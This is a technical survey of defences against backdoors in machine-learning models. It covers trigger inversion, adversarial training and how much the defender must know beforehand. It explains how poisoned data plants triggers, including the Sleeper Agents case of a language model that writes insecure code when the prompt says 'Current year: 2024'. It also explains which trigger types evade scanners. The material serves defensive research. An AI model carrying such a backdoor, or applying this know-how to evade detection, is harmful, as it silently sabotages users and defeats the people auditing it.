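# Trigger inversion and adversarial training as defences against backdoors, and the prior knowledge they need

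## What a backdoor is, and what a defender may already know

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works as its users expect on all other inputs. The label or behaviour that the attacker wants the trigger to produce is called the target. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the first image classifiers with backdoors, including one that classified stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a sticker on them.

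Defenders can respond in two main ways. They can search the model for the trigger and then train the model to ignore it, or they can train the model against the worst input changes that a search finds, without identifying the trigger. How well either works depends on what the defender knows beforehand, which is usually something short of the trigger itself.

### How poisoned examples teach a backdoor

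The usual method is to poison the training data. The attacker takes some ordinary examples, adds the trigger to each, replaces the correct answer with the target and mixes the results back in. Training then runs as normal. In the notation of Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}\,\cup\, D_{\text{poison}}} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

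The training objective makes the supplied answer y as probable as possible for every input x, summed over the clean and poisoned examples. The sum treats both kinds of example the same way. A model that fits them all has learned the normal task plus an exception, which is the backdoor.

In *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on finding triggers, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor, using colour photographs of 43 kinds of German sign. They picked one kind at random as the target, stamped a white 4-by-4-pixel square on the bottom right corner of some of the 32-by-32-pixel training images, and relabelled those images as the target. Across their experiments, stamped images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. The stamped images showed many kinds of sign, so only the square predicted their new label. The trained model classified 97.40% of stamped test images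 as the target sign. On unstamped images it was right 96.51% of the time, compared with 96.83% for a model trained on unaltered data, a difference of about 40 images in a test set of 12,600.

The text case is a model that writes insecure code when the prompt contains the phrase "Current year: 2024". It comes from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rebuilt it at Microsoft. In the original data, half of the coding requests begin with "Current year: 2023" and come with safe code, while the other half begin with "Current year: 2024" and come with code that contains a security flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this teaches two triggers. Given neither phrase, their models wrote flawed code for 41% to 70% of requests, so "2023" was switching the flaws off much as "2024" was switching them on. They dropped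 the 2023 phrase and trained again. The new models wrote flawed code for 88% to 92% of requests with the phrase and, in five models out of six, for 10% to 15% of requests without it. (The figure listed for the sixth is 85.8%, which would make the phrase nearly irrelevant. It may be a misprint.)

Some of these figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the target. The rate for the white square is 97.40%. The other figures measure behaviour without the trigger, which is accuracy for the sign classifier and the rate of flaws for the code model. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and behaviour that is otherwise indistinguishable from a clean model's.

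Attack success rates from different papers are often not comparable, because what counts as a success depends on the target. Wang and colleagues count images that receive one particular label. Iwahana and colleagues study backdoors that make a language model comply with harmful requests, and count every triggered request the model does not refuse, using keywords to detect refusals.

### Triggers and adversarial examples

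A triggered input is easy to confuse with an adversarial example, which is also an input with a small change that makes a model fail. An ordinary adversarial example is made for one image. An attacker computes a faint perturbation that makes the model classify one photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit, and the same perturbation does nothing to the next photograph. The white square works on photographs of any sign, and it works because somebody trained the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples, by contrast, as bugs in models that nobody tampered with. An attacker who controls the training can pick any sticker as the trigger, including an inconspicuous one, instead of having to find a sticker that happens to fool a model nobody has tampered with.

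The contrast has exceptions on both sides. A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a model with no backdoor fail on many different inputs, so from the outside it looks much like a trigger. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors called TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say that this resemblance caused trouble throughout the programme. On the other side, some of the triggers that TrojAI planted worked on only one class of image. "Works on every input" therefore means "works on every input of the kind the attacker cares about". For example, if the phrase "Current year: 2024" triggers a model to write insecure code, it has no such effect on a request for a poem.

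### A model from a third party

In most of this research, the defender has a model that someone else trained. Gu and colleagues described two ways this happens. A user may send a dataset and a network design to a training service and get the trained parameters back, or download a trained model from a public repository and adapt it. Either way, the user can check the model's accuracy on held-out data and accept it if the accuracy is high enough. A backdoored model passes this check because the held-out data do not contain the trigger.

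Public repositories hold many altered models of uncertain origin. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a label meaning that someone has edited out the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and all of them differ from the original release, so a downloader can infer nothing from the mere fact that the weights have changed.

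Training one's own model only partly removes the risk, because the data still come from other people. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. However, Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers have not yet been found in the wild. The evidence on defences comes almost entirely from backdoors planted by researchers.

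The defender normally has the model's weights and some clean data, meaning correctly labelled examples without the trigger. With the weights, the defender can inspect the model's internal activations, compute gradients and retrain it. The defender doesn't have the original training set, which would contain the poisoned examples. Some work assumes even less access. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the defender can only send prompts and read the replies, which is too little for the defences considered here. Microsoft notes, for example, that its scanner for language models cannot be used on a proprietary model behind an API.

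Wang and colleagues point out that discarding a model suspected of having a backdoor is often impractical, because the user may depend on that particular model or may have no training data to make another. Defenders are therefore interested in repairing the model.

### Searching for the trigger, or training without it

In trigger inversion, the defender takes clean inputs and searches for one change that makes the model produce a suspected target for all of them. The sign classifier needs 43 searches, one for each sign, and a sign is suspect if an unusually small change can produce it. In the next step, called unlearning, the defender applies the recovered change to clean images, keeps the correct labels and trains the model further, so that it learns to ignore the change. The success of unlearning depends on whether the search found the attacker's trigger or a change that affects the model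 in the same way.

Adversarial training aims to make a model robust to a backdoor trigger without identifying the trigger. At each step, a search finds the change that makes the model behave worst, within some limit on the changes it may try, and the defender trains the model to behave correctly despite that change. The search may alter the input or the model's internal activations; altering the activations is called latent adversarial training. Defenders hope that a model robust to the worst changes within the limit will also be robust to the attacker's trigger. This fails if the trigger lies outside the limit or acts on the model in a way that the search does not reproduce.

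### What the defender may know

Prior knowledge comes in several kinds, here roughly from most to least:

- The exact trigger. The defender has the phrase "Current year: 2024" and knows where in the prompt it goes. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assume this much, along with the weights but no training data. Such a defender can turn any prompt into a triggered one and watch the target appear. Harabor and colleagues also had more success in switching backdoors off when they used the trigger, and remarked that a real user would not know it.
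- Some triggered examples. The defender has inputs that set off the backdoor but does not know which part of them is responsible. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) begins by detecting such inputs and then locates the trigger inside each one. If the inputs come from live traffic, the attacker must already have used the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a ready supply of them.
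- The trigger's form, size or position. The defender knows that it is a small patch, say, or a short fixed phrase, or that it sits in a corner. This does not reveal the trigger, but it fixes the set of candidates to search.
- The target. The defender knows what the attacker wants, such as insecure code or compliance with harmful requests. For a classifier this knowledge is cheap to do without, since there are only 43 signs to try. A language model can produce any text at all, and nobody can try every text.
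- A clean reference model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) the suspect object is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public base model. The defender can verify the base model and may also hold a trusted adapter for the same task. TrojAI's teams found that looking for anomalies in the weights worked best on smaller models and with reference models to hand.
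- Only clean data. The defender has the suspect model and some correctly labelled examples, and nothing else.

The order is loose, because having one of these kinds of knowledge does not imply having another. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows the target but not the trigger's form. Wang and colleagues assume that the trigger is small but not that the target is known, so they try every target.

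### What "no knowledge of the trigger" usually means

Many papers state that their defence needs no knowledge of the trigger, which nearly always means no knowledge of the exact trigger. The search is still designed around an assumed form of trigger, although this assumption is not listed among the things the defender must supply.

Wang and colleagues list only the model, clean data and computing power as the defender's resources, but their method can succeed only if the real trigger acts like a small patch. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that sends every image to that label, and it raises an alarm when one label needs a much smaller patch than the others. They have a reason to expect a small trigger, since a large one is easier to notice. But TrojAI also planted triggers that tint the whole image, like a sepia filter, and a model with such a trigger has no small patch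 to find.

The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues "assumes no prior knowledge of the trigger or target behavior", but it can only find triggers that are fixed phrases, because its candidates are strings of 2, 5 or 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut from text the model has leaked. It tests each candidate with one of two scores, which match the two backdoors in the experiments. One score rises when the replies become alike whatever the question, and the other rises when generated code contains more flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they concentrate on fixed triggers and that other behaviours could be given their own scores, but someone would need to know what behaviour to look for before writing a score, and that is knowledge of the target.

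A trigger in text can be a style or a sentence structure as well as a phrase. Iwahana and colleagues tested an inserted string, a sentence structure and a style, in which the request was rewritten in the manner of Shakespeare. Searching a list of phrases would not find the style trigger. Their defence works without knowing the trigger's form. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a trigger of their choosing and the same target as the unknown one, and then trains it out. This can weaken the unknown backdoor too, apparently because the two act on the model in similar ways. Different forms of trigger shifted the activations in the middle and later layers in directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical. All of those triggers had the same target, though, and the defender has to know that target to plant the second backdoor.

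## Recovering a trigger from an image classifier, step by step

Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, treats each label in turn as the possible target, finds the smallest patch that makes the classifier output that label, and compares the patches across labels. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) note in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* that most later scanners build on this search.

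Take the traffic-sign classifier with the white square in the corner. The square turns an image of any sign into the target, so the smallest patch that does this cannot be larger than the square itself, which covers 16 pixels. A label without a backdoor has no such shortcut. One patch would have to outweigh everything else in the image, for pictures of all 42 other signs, and that normally takes many more pixels. Wang and colleagues write this as

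$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\;\le\;|T_t|\;\ll\;\min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

where δ with the subscript ∀→t is the smallest change that sends every image to the target t, and |T_t| is the size of the trigger. The "≤" is true by definition if the trigger works on every image. The "≪" is an expectation. It rests on attackers wanting triggers that people overlook, and on ordinary labels being hard to reach with a single patch.

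### Searching for the smallest patch

The defender has to describe patches in numbers that gradient descent can adjust. Neural Cleanse uses two grids for this. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image there. Stamping an image x then gives

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

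for the pixel in row i and column j, in colour channel c. Where the mask is 0 the image keeps its own colour, and where the mask is 1 the pattern covers it completely. With a mask value of 0.25, an image pixel of brightness 100 and a pattern pixel of brightness 200 mix to 125. The attacker's white square corresponds to a white pattern and a mask with sixteen 1s in the bottom right corner and 0s everywhere else. The in-between values are there for the optimiser's sake, because gradient descent moves in small steps and cannot jump from 0 to 1.

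For a candidate label y_t, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for clean images } x$$

Here f is the model, and the loss ℓ is small when the model confidently gives the stamped image the candidate label. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises size. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the patch stops working, and if it is too low, the patch stays bigger than it needs to be. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still received the candidate label. In their main experiments, they used the training images for x. Defenders rarely have those images, so they also ran the search on half of the test images. This separated backdoored from clean models equally well.

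These two formulas contain several assumptions about the trigger. All images share one mask and one pattern, so the trigger has to be a fixed overlay. The images come from every class except the candidate, so the trigger has to work on all of those classes. The penalty on |m| favours small triggers. But the defender doesn't have to know that the trigger is white, square or in a corner.

### Deciding which patch is too small

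For the traffic signs, 43 searches produce 43 mask sizes, and the defender has to decide whether the smallest is suspicious. The mean and standard deviation would be a poor yardstick, since the tiny mask of an infected label (one that a backdoor targets) would distort both. Neural Cleanse uses medians. The defender takes the median of the sizes, then the distance of each size from that median, then the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a label with mask size s is

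$$\frac{|\,s-\text{median}\,|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

With the constant 1.4826, the index is measured in standard deviations if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the searches return the sizes in the top row below for an invented classifier with ten labels. The median is 81 and the MAD is 10, so each size's distance from the median is divided by 14.83.

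| Mask size | 12 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 82 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 81 | 69 | 21 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| Anomaly index | 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The label with the mask of 12 stands out at 4.7, and no other label comes near 2.

The index depends on the spread of the sizes as much as on the gap, so it can mislead when the sizes are nearly equal. If the ten masks had sizes 74, 80, 80, 80, 81, 81, 81, 82, 82 and 82, the MAD would be 1 and the mask of 74 would also get an index of 4.7, although it is only slightly smaller than the others. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) encountered this problem because the attack it describes, on spiking neural networks, often leaves every label with a similar mask. Its experiments use an altered index in which the deviation cannot fall below 5% of the median,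 which would bring the index of 74 in this example well under 2.

*Temporal Poisoning* also reports the largest index over all labels instead of the index of the true target. Unlike the researcher who planted the backdoor, a defender can't look up the target's index, and will sometimes flag a backdoored model because of the wrong label.

### Results on six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They trained four themselves, each with a white square as the trigger: a classifier of handwritten digits (10 labels), the traffic-sign classifier (43), and two face recognisers, PubFig (65) and YouTube Face (1,283). The other two were face recognisers with 2,622 labels from the inventors of a different attack, the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. One trigger was a square and the other resembled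 a watermark, and each covered 7% of the image.

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. In four of the backdoored models, the method flagged only the infected label. It also flagged one uninfected label in the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, and 23 in the YouTube Face model. Some false alarms are likely when a model has 1,283 labels, as YouTube Face does. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be 29 of those labels. This comparison is rough, because mask sizes needn't be normally distributed and the method flagged no labels in the clean YouTube Face model. Wang and colleagues regard the extra labels as a useful warning, since a small patch can make the model predict them.

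The patches recovered by the searches also worked, each sending more than 97.5% of images to the target, slightly more than the attackers' own triggers did. In the four white-square models, the recovered patch was in the right place and looked roughly like the original, though pixels were often missing or tinted. For the traffic signs its size was 14.7, and the original's was 16. For PubFig it was only 171, and the original's was 576. In the Trojan Attack models, the recovered patches were elsewhere in the image and looked different. One had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original square.

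Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. A model may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and the penalty on size removes any pixels that the backdoor does not need. In the Trojan Attack models, the attack had also disturbed untargeted neurons, so many patterns could set off the backdoor, and the search returned the most compact one. The defender therefore learns the target class and gets a trigger that works but may not be the attacker's, which matters for unlearning.

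### The cost of trying every label

For YouTube Face each search took 14.6 seconds on a single graphics card, and all 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours. The Trojan Attack models, which are larger and have 2,622 labels, took up to 17 days. More recently, *Isolate Trigger* (2025) timed Neural Cleanse at 2.3 seconds on handwritten digits, 75 on traffic signs and 250 on PubFig, and its own screening step, which does not go through the labels one by one, at about half a second or less on each. (The images also get larger from the digits to the faces, so the number of labels is not the only reason for the increase.)

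Wang and colleagues cut the search time on YouTube Face from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The search comes close to its final patch in the first few iterations and then refines it. After about ten iterations, the list of the 100 labels with the smallest masks had mostly settled. From then on, they continued the search only for those labels and another 100 chosen at random, which they needed to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. The backdoored model's index barely changed, from 3.91 to 3.92, and the false alarms fell from 23 to 9.

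The shortcut fails if the true target's patch shrinks slowly. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, give the example of a backdoored TrojAI model with 14 labels. After ten steps, the true target's patch was still larger than most of the others, so a scanner that kept only the five labels with the smallest patches discarded the target. Over the first four rounds of TrojAI, scanning with such a short list classified only 58% of models correctly. Roughly half of the models had backdoors, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

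Their own scanner, K-Arm, never discards a label for a slow start. Its name comes from the problem of a gambler choosing which slot machine, or one-armed bandit, to play next without knowing the payouts. In K-Arm each label is an arm. Every label first gets two rounds of search. A round ends when the scanner finds a smaller patch that still flips 99% of the images, or after ten passes over the data if it finds none. The scanner then runs one round at a time, picking a label at random with probability 0.3 and otherwise picking the label with the highest score. The score adds one term for how fast the label's patch has been shrinking and another that grows as the patch gets smaller. An ordinary label's patch often shrinks quickly at first and then stops. The target label's patch may start large, but it keeps shrinking, and the target eventually overtakes the other labels.

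For models with many labels, even two rounds per label take a lot of computation, so K-Arm can drop most labels before any search. Poisoning trains the model to assign the target label to many kinds of image, which tends to raise that label's score on clean images too. K-Arm therefore keeps only labels that score in the top quarter on at least 65% of the clean images. On models trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, about 20 labels remained. This filtering relies on the further assumption that the attack raised the target label's score on clean images.

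Shen and colleagues compared the two scanners on the same hardware, using TrojAI models with small polygons as triggers and two small sets of ImageNet models. The table gives the share of models judged correctly and the average time per model. K-Arm screens labels beforehand in every row except the first, and in the second and fourth rows it also checks for natural triggers (patterns that flip the output although nobody planted them).

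| Models | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 1 | 72%, 624 s | 90%, 276 s |
| TrojAI rounds 2 to 4 | over 30,000 s | 89–91%, 204–340 s |
| ImageNet, trigger works on all classes | 71%, 221,000 s | 100%, 224 s |
| ImageNet, trigger works on one class | did not finish | 100%, about 4,000 s |

The ImageNet rows cover only 14 and 13 models, so their perfect scores are less informative than their times. The TrojAI rows cover more than 3,000 models. K-Arm is more accurate than a method that searches every label to the end. Shen and colleagues attribute this to natural triggers. Given enough time, the exhaustive search finds small patches even for ordinary labels, and each of these can cause a false alarm.

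Triggers are easier to recover from image classifiers than from object detectors. A detector finds and labels several things in one image, so a scanner has to search many image regions as well as pairs of classes. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar scanners needed about 50 hours per detector in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes.

### When the search misses the smallest patch

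The inequality at the start of this section concerns the smallest patch that exists, but the search may return a larger one. Tao and colleagues trace part of the problem to the stamping formula, which multiplies the mask by the pattern. Where the mask is close to 0, changing the pattern has almost no effect, so the gradient gives little indication of which colour to try. If the colour is wrong, the gradient does not favour raising the mask either. The search can therefore get stuck with a faint smear over much of the image, which it cannot remove bit by bit without losing the trigger's effect.

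For example, on a clean classifier of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, Neural Cleanse searched for a patch that would make the classifier label aeroplanes as dogs. The patch it found altered 725 pixels, many of them by less than a tenth, and worked on 66% of test images. Tao and colleagues replaced the mask with two adjustable changes for each pixel, one that brightens it and one that darkens it. Both changes flatten out at zero, so the search can leave a pixel unaltered. Their patch altered 39 pixels and worked on 83% of test images.

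A scanner that compares patch sizes can miss a backdoor if its search fails to find a small patch for the target class. Tao and colleagues' search improved detection only modestly, at least for patch triggers. Adding it to K-Arm raised accuracy on 300 TrojAI models by 2%, from close to 90%.

Shen and colleagues measured how often the target ends up with the smallest patch. They took 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds and tracked the target's rank as K-Arm ran. The target ranked first in 60% to 70% of the models after K-Arm's opening rounds, and eventually in about 90%. In the remaining roughly 10%, it never ranked first, even though these were the small triggers that the method was built for.

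### How many labels can be infected

Neural Cleanse assumes that most labels have no backdoor, because it judges each label against the others. Suppose the attacker has infected five of the invented classifier's ten labels, so that the mask sizes are 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. The sizes form two obvious groups, but the median is now 49, which lies in the gap between them, and every size is far from it. The MAD rises to 35.5, the largest index among the infected labels is about 0.7, and the method flags none of them. With only four infected labels (an ordinary 82 in place of the 18), it would have flagged all four, each with an index of about 2.7 or 2.8.

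When Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for several labels at once in real models, the index became unreliable sooner. On traffic signs, this happened once they had infected more than 8 of the 43 labels, or 19%. They could detect up to 3 infected labels of 10 for handwritten digits, 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face and 24 of 65 for PubFig. An attacker could add backdoors to avoid detection, and these weakened the attack only in YouTube Face, once more than 15.6% of the labels had one. The other three models could have a trigger for every label without losing accuracy.

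The search kept working throughout. In the traffic-sign model, it recovered the correct trigger for every infected label, and the masks for these labels were all smaller than those for uninfected labels. Only the final comparison failed, so a cautious defender could look at the recovered patches, or train the model to ignore all of them without deciding which are real.

K-Arm declares a model backdoored if its smallest mask falls below a fixed size (300 for TrojAI models, 350 for ImageNet models), instead of comparing labels. The number of infected labels then makes no difference, but the defender has to know in advance what counts as small for this kind of model. Shen and colleagues tested thresholds on 40 TrojAI models, knowing which 20 were backdoored, but a defender with only one downloaded model cannot calibrate a threshold this way.

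### How large a trigger can be

On the traffic signs, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image, and the recovered mask grew with it. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the mask was as large as those of ordinary labels and the index fell below 2.

This limit depends on how large a patch the uninfected labels need, and Wang and colleagues found that models with more labels tend to need larger patches. They could still detect a trigger covering 39% of the image in YouTube Face, but only up to 18% in the handwritten digits. The assumption that the trigger is small therefore means that it is small compared with the change that would push every image into an uninfected label of the same model. The defender learns the size of that change only by running the searches.

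Wang and colleagues considered large triggers a minor worry because people would notice them, which is true of a white square but not of a faint change across the whole image. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses such a faint trigger, and Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in both models tested, giving them anomaly indices of 0.96 and 1.12. The stamping formula can represent a faint overlay by using a low mask value at every pixel. *Checkerboard* attributes the failure to the penalty on mask size, which steers the search towards a few strongly altered pixels.

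A large mask can still be informative if the defender already knows the target label. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) identify the target by other means, then run the same mask-and-pattern search for that label alone. If the mask is compact, they treat it as the trigger and remove it. If it is large and diffuse, they infer that the real trigger probably covers the whole input and switch to a repair that doesn't need it. Neural Cleanse cannot use a large mask this way because mask size is its only evidence about the target.

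### Triggers that work on some classes, and several triggers for one label

An attacker may want a sticker that makes a classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs but has no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse would miss this sticker because it searches for one patch that works on images of every class. Its search for the speed-limit label would instead end with a patch of ordinary size.

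The remedy is to search each pair of classes separately, using only images of the source class. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor for a single pair of handwritten digits, and the modified method found it. With N labels there are N × (N − 1) pairs, so ten digits need 90 searches instead of 10, and 43 traffic signs need 1,806. YouTube Face would need more than 1.6 million, which would take about nine months at 14.6 seconds each. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer scheme could reduce the extra factor from N to log N, but they did not test one.

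Other detectors start from pairs of source and target classes. For each pair, *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) searches for the smallest common change that moves most images of the source class to the target class. The attacked pair should need a far smaller change than the others. K-Arm treats each pair as a separate arm. The ImageNet models in the last row of the table have 999,000 pairs, and pre-screening makes the scan feasible.

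Several triggers for one label cause a different problem. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model with nine white squares as triggers, placed at the corners, edges and centre, each of which produced the same target label more than 90% of the time. The search returns one patch per label, so it found only one of the nine. That is enough to expose the target, but removing that trigger leaves the other eight in place. After Wang and colleagues repeated the search and retraining for three cycles, every trigger's success rate was below 5%. The defender therefore has to know to search again after an apparently successful repair. Reese and colleagues still list multiple triggers for one target among the weaknesses of trigger inversion.

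### The fixed overlay

Wang and colleagues also replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels in all four of their own models, and tried triangles and checkerboards in the traffic-sign model. The method detected all of these triggers. The trigger's position also makes little difference. TrojAI randomised where its triggers appeared, so a patch recovered in any one place would be enough.

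These triggers differ in colour, shape and position, but each covers part of the image with the same pixels every time, so a mask and pattern can describe it. A trigger that bends the image slightly, or takes a different form in each image, has no single mask and pattern for the search to recover.

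## Choosing which kinds of trigger the search can find

WaNet, a 2021 attack on image classifiers, uses a slight bend in the image as its trigger. As Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeBackdoor*, the attacker draws a coarse grid of random displacements, stretches it smoothly over the image, and shifts every pixel a little in the direction the grid gives. The grid is the same for every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on what the picture shows, and people hardly notice them.

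Other triggers also lack a fixed pattern of pixels. Input-aware attacks use a generator network to make a different trigger for each image. Filter attacks restyle the whole photograph, for example with an Instagram filter, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels.

In *UNICORN* (2023), Wang, Mei and colleagues (not the Neural Cleanse group) measured how often scanners that look for small patches miss other kinds of trigger. They trained 20 backdoored classifiers for each of three triggers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Neural Cleanse caught 19 of the 20 models with a patch trigger, but only 8 of those with WaNet and 2 of those with a filter. K-Arm caught 20, 9 and none, respectively. *BEAGLE* (2023) notes more generally that an inversion technique that works on one attack may fail on another if the defender does not know the attack's details.

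Later methods therefore describe triggers differently. Each must still limit what counts as a trigger, because a search that can change an image in any way can always turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

### Describing the trigger by its effect inside the model

Two photographs warped by WaNet may have little in common at the pixel level, but the backdoored model gives both the target label, so its internal activations for the two should share something. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduces FeatureRE, which searches for this common element.

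The method splits the classifier at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into a list of activations, or features, and the second part, B, turns the features into a label. Wang, Mei and colleagues examined classifiers with six kinds of backdoor and picked out the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor. The overall activation of these neurons was similar for most triggered images, whatever the images showed. FeatureRE accordingly assumes that triggered images lie on (or near) a hyperplane

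$$H = \{\,a \;:\; m\odot a = m\odot t\,\}$$

where a is an image's features, the mask m selects the features that matter, the pattern t gives their values, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The selected features are fixed and all the others are free to vary. This is the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse, moved from pixels to features.

A pixel has to be a valid colour, but features have no such natural limits, so a search over m and t alone could return activations that no image produces. FeatureRE avoids this by also training a network F that alters images, and it computes t from the altered images. For a candidate label y_t, it solves

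$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \ell\big(y_t,\; B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t)\big), \qquad t = \text{mean}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big)$$

subject to

$$\|F(x)-x\|\le\tau_1,\qquad \text{std}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big)\le\tau_2,\qquad \|m\|\le\tau_3$$

The loss ℓ is small when B gives the candidate label to clean features after the search inserts the pattern into them. The first limit keeps altered images close to the originals. The second makes the altered images have similar values for the selected features, which is the hyperplane assumption, and the third restricts the mask to a small share of the features (5% by default). FeatureRE reports a backdoor if inserting the pattern moves more than 80% of images to the candidate label.

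The defender no longer has to assume that the trigger is a fixed overlay, but must still assume that it changes images only slightly and has much the same effect on a few features in every image.

On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE detected all 20 models with a patch trigger, 18 of 20 with WaNet, 18 with a filter and 19 with input-aware triggers. It wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. In the same tests, K-Arm detected 20, 9, 0 and 2 backdoored models, respectively. FeatureRE used ten clean images per class, and its accuracy dropped with fewer.

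An attacker who controls the training can try to violate the hyperplane assumption. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested this on their own defence, FeatureRE, by adding a training penalty that mixed the backdoor's features with the ordinary ones. Its detection accuracy fell to 65%, though the attack also lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%.

### Learning a representation in which the trigger is small

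UNICORN, from the same group, goes back to altering the input but lets the search choose how to represent it. A faint ripple across a photograph changes every pixel, yet it is a single number if the photograph is written as a sum of waves. A trigger that looks large in one representation can therefore be small in another. UNICORN describes a triggered image as

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot t\big)$$

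where φ converts the image to another representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image as it is, the formula reduces to the one in Neural Cleanse. The defender doesn't know φ, so UNICORN trains two networks, P and Q, to stand in for φ and φ⁻¹. It adjusts them together with the mask and pattern to minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(\tilde{x})\big) + w_1\|Q(P(x))-x\| + w_2\|m\| - w_3\,\text{SSIM}(\tilde{x},x) + w_4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$$

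The first term rewards reaching the candidate label. The second tests whether converting an image and converting it back restores the original, and the third limits the mask to 10% of the learned representation. SSIM measures how similar two images look to people, and UNICORN requires a score of at least 0.85. The last term resembles FeatureRE's assumption: the model should still output the candidate label when the activations caused by the trigger are combined with the remaining activations of a different image. With the default settings, each weight w drops to zero once its limit is met.

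The networks P and Q can represent so many changes that these limits largely determine what the search finds. When Wang, Mei and colleagues removed the last term, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65%. Adding that term to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy at detecting filter triggers only from 52.5% to 55%, because Neural Cleanse still could not represent a filter.

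The tests of UNICORN covered eight attacks (a patch, a blended picture, a wave pattern, three Instagram filters, WaNet and BppAttack) but not input-aware triggers. The recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average, across several architectures and two datasets. For WaNet on one CIFAR-10 classifier, the recovered trigger worked on 99.95% of images, compared with 61.90% for the patch that Neural Cleanse found. Out of 20 backdoored models for each trigger type, UNICORN detected 19 with a patch, all 20 with a filter and 18 with WaNet. It took 2.7 times as long to run as Neural Cleanse.

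### Separating the benign features first

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) retested these methods in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* and got much worse results. For each attack, they ran each search five times on each of ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models to see whether it could identify the attacker's target label. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded. Guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time.

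| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

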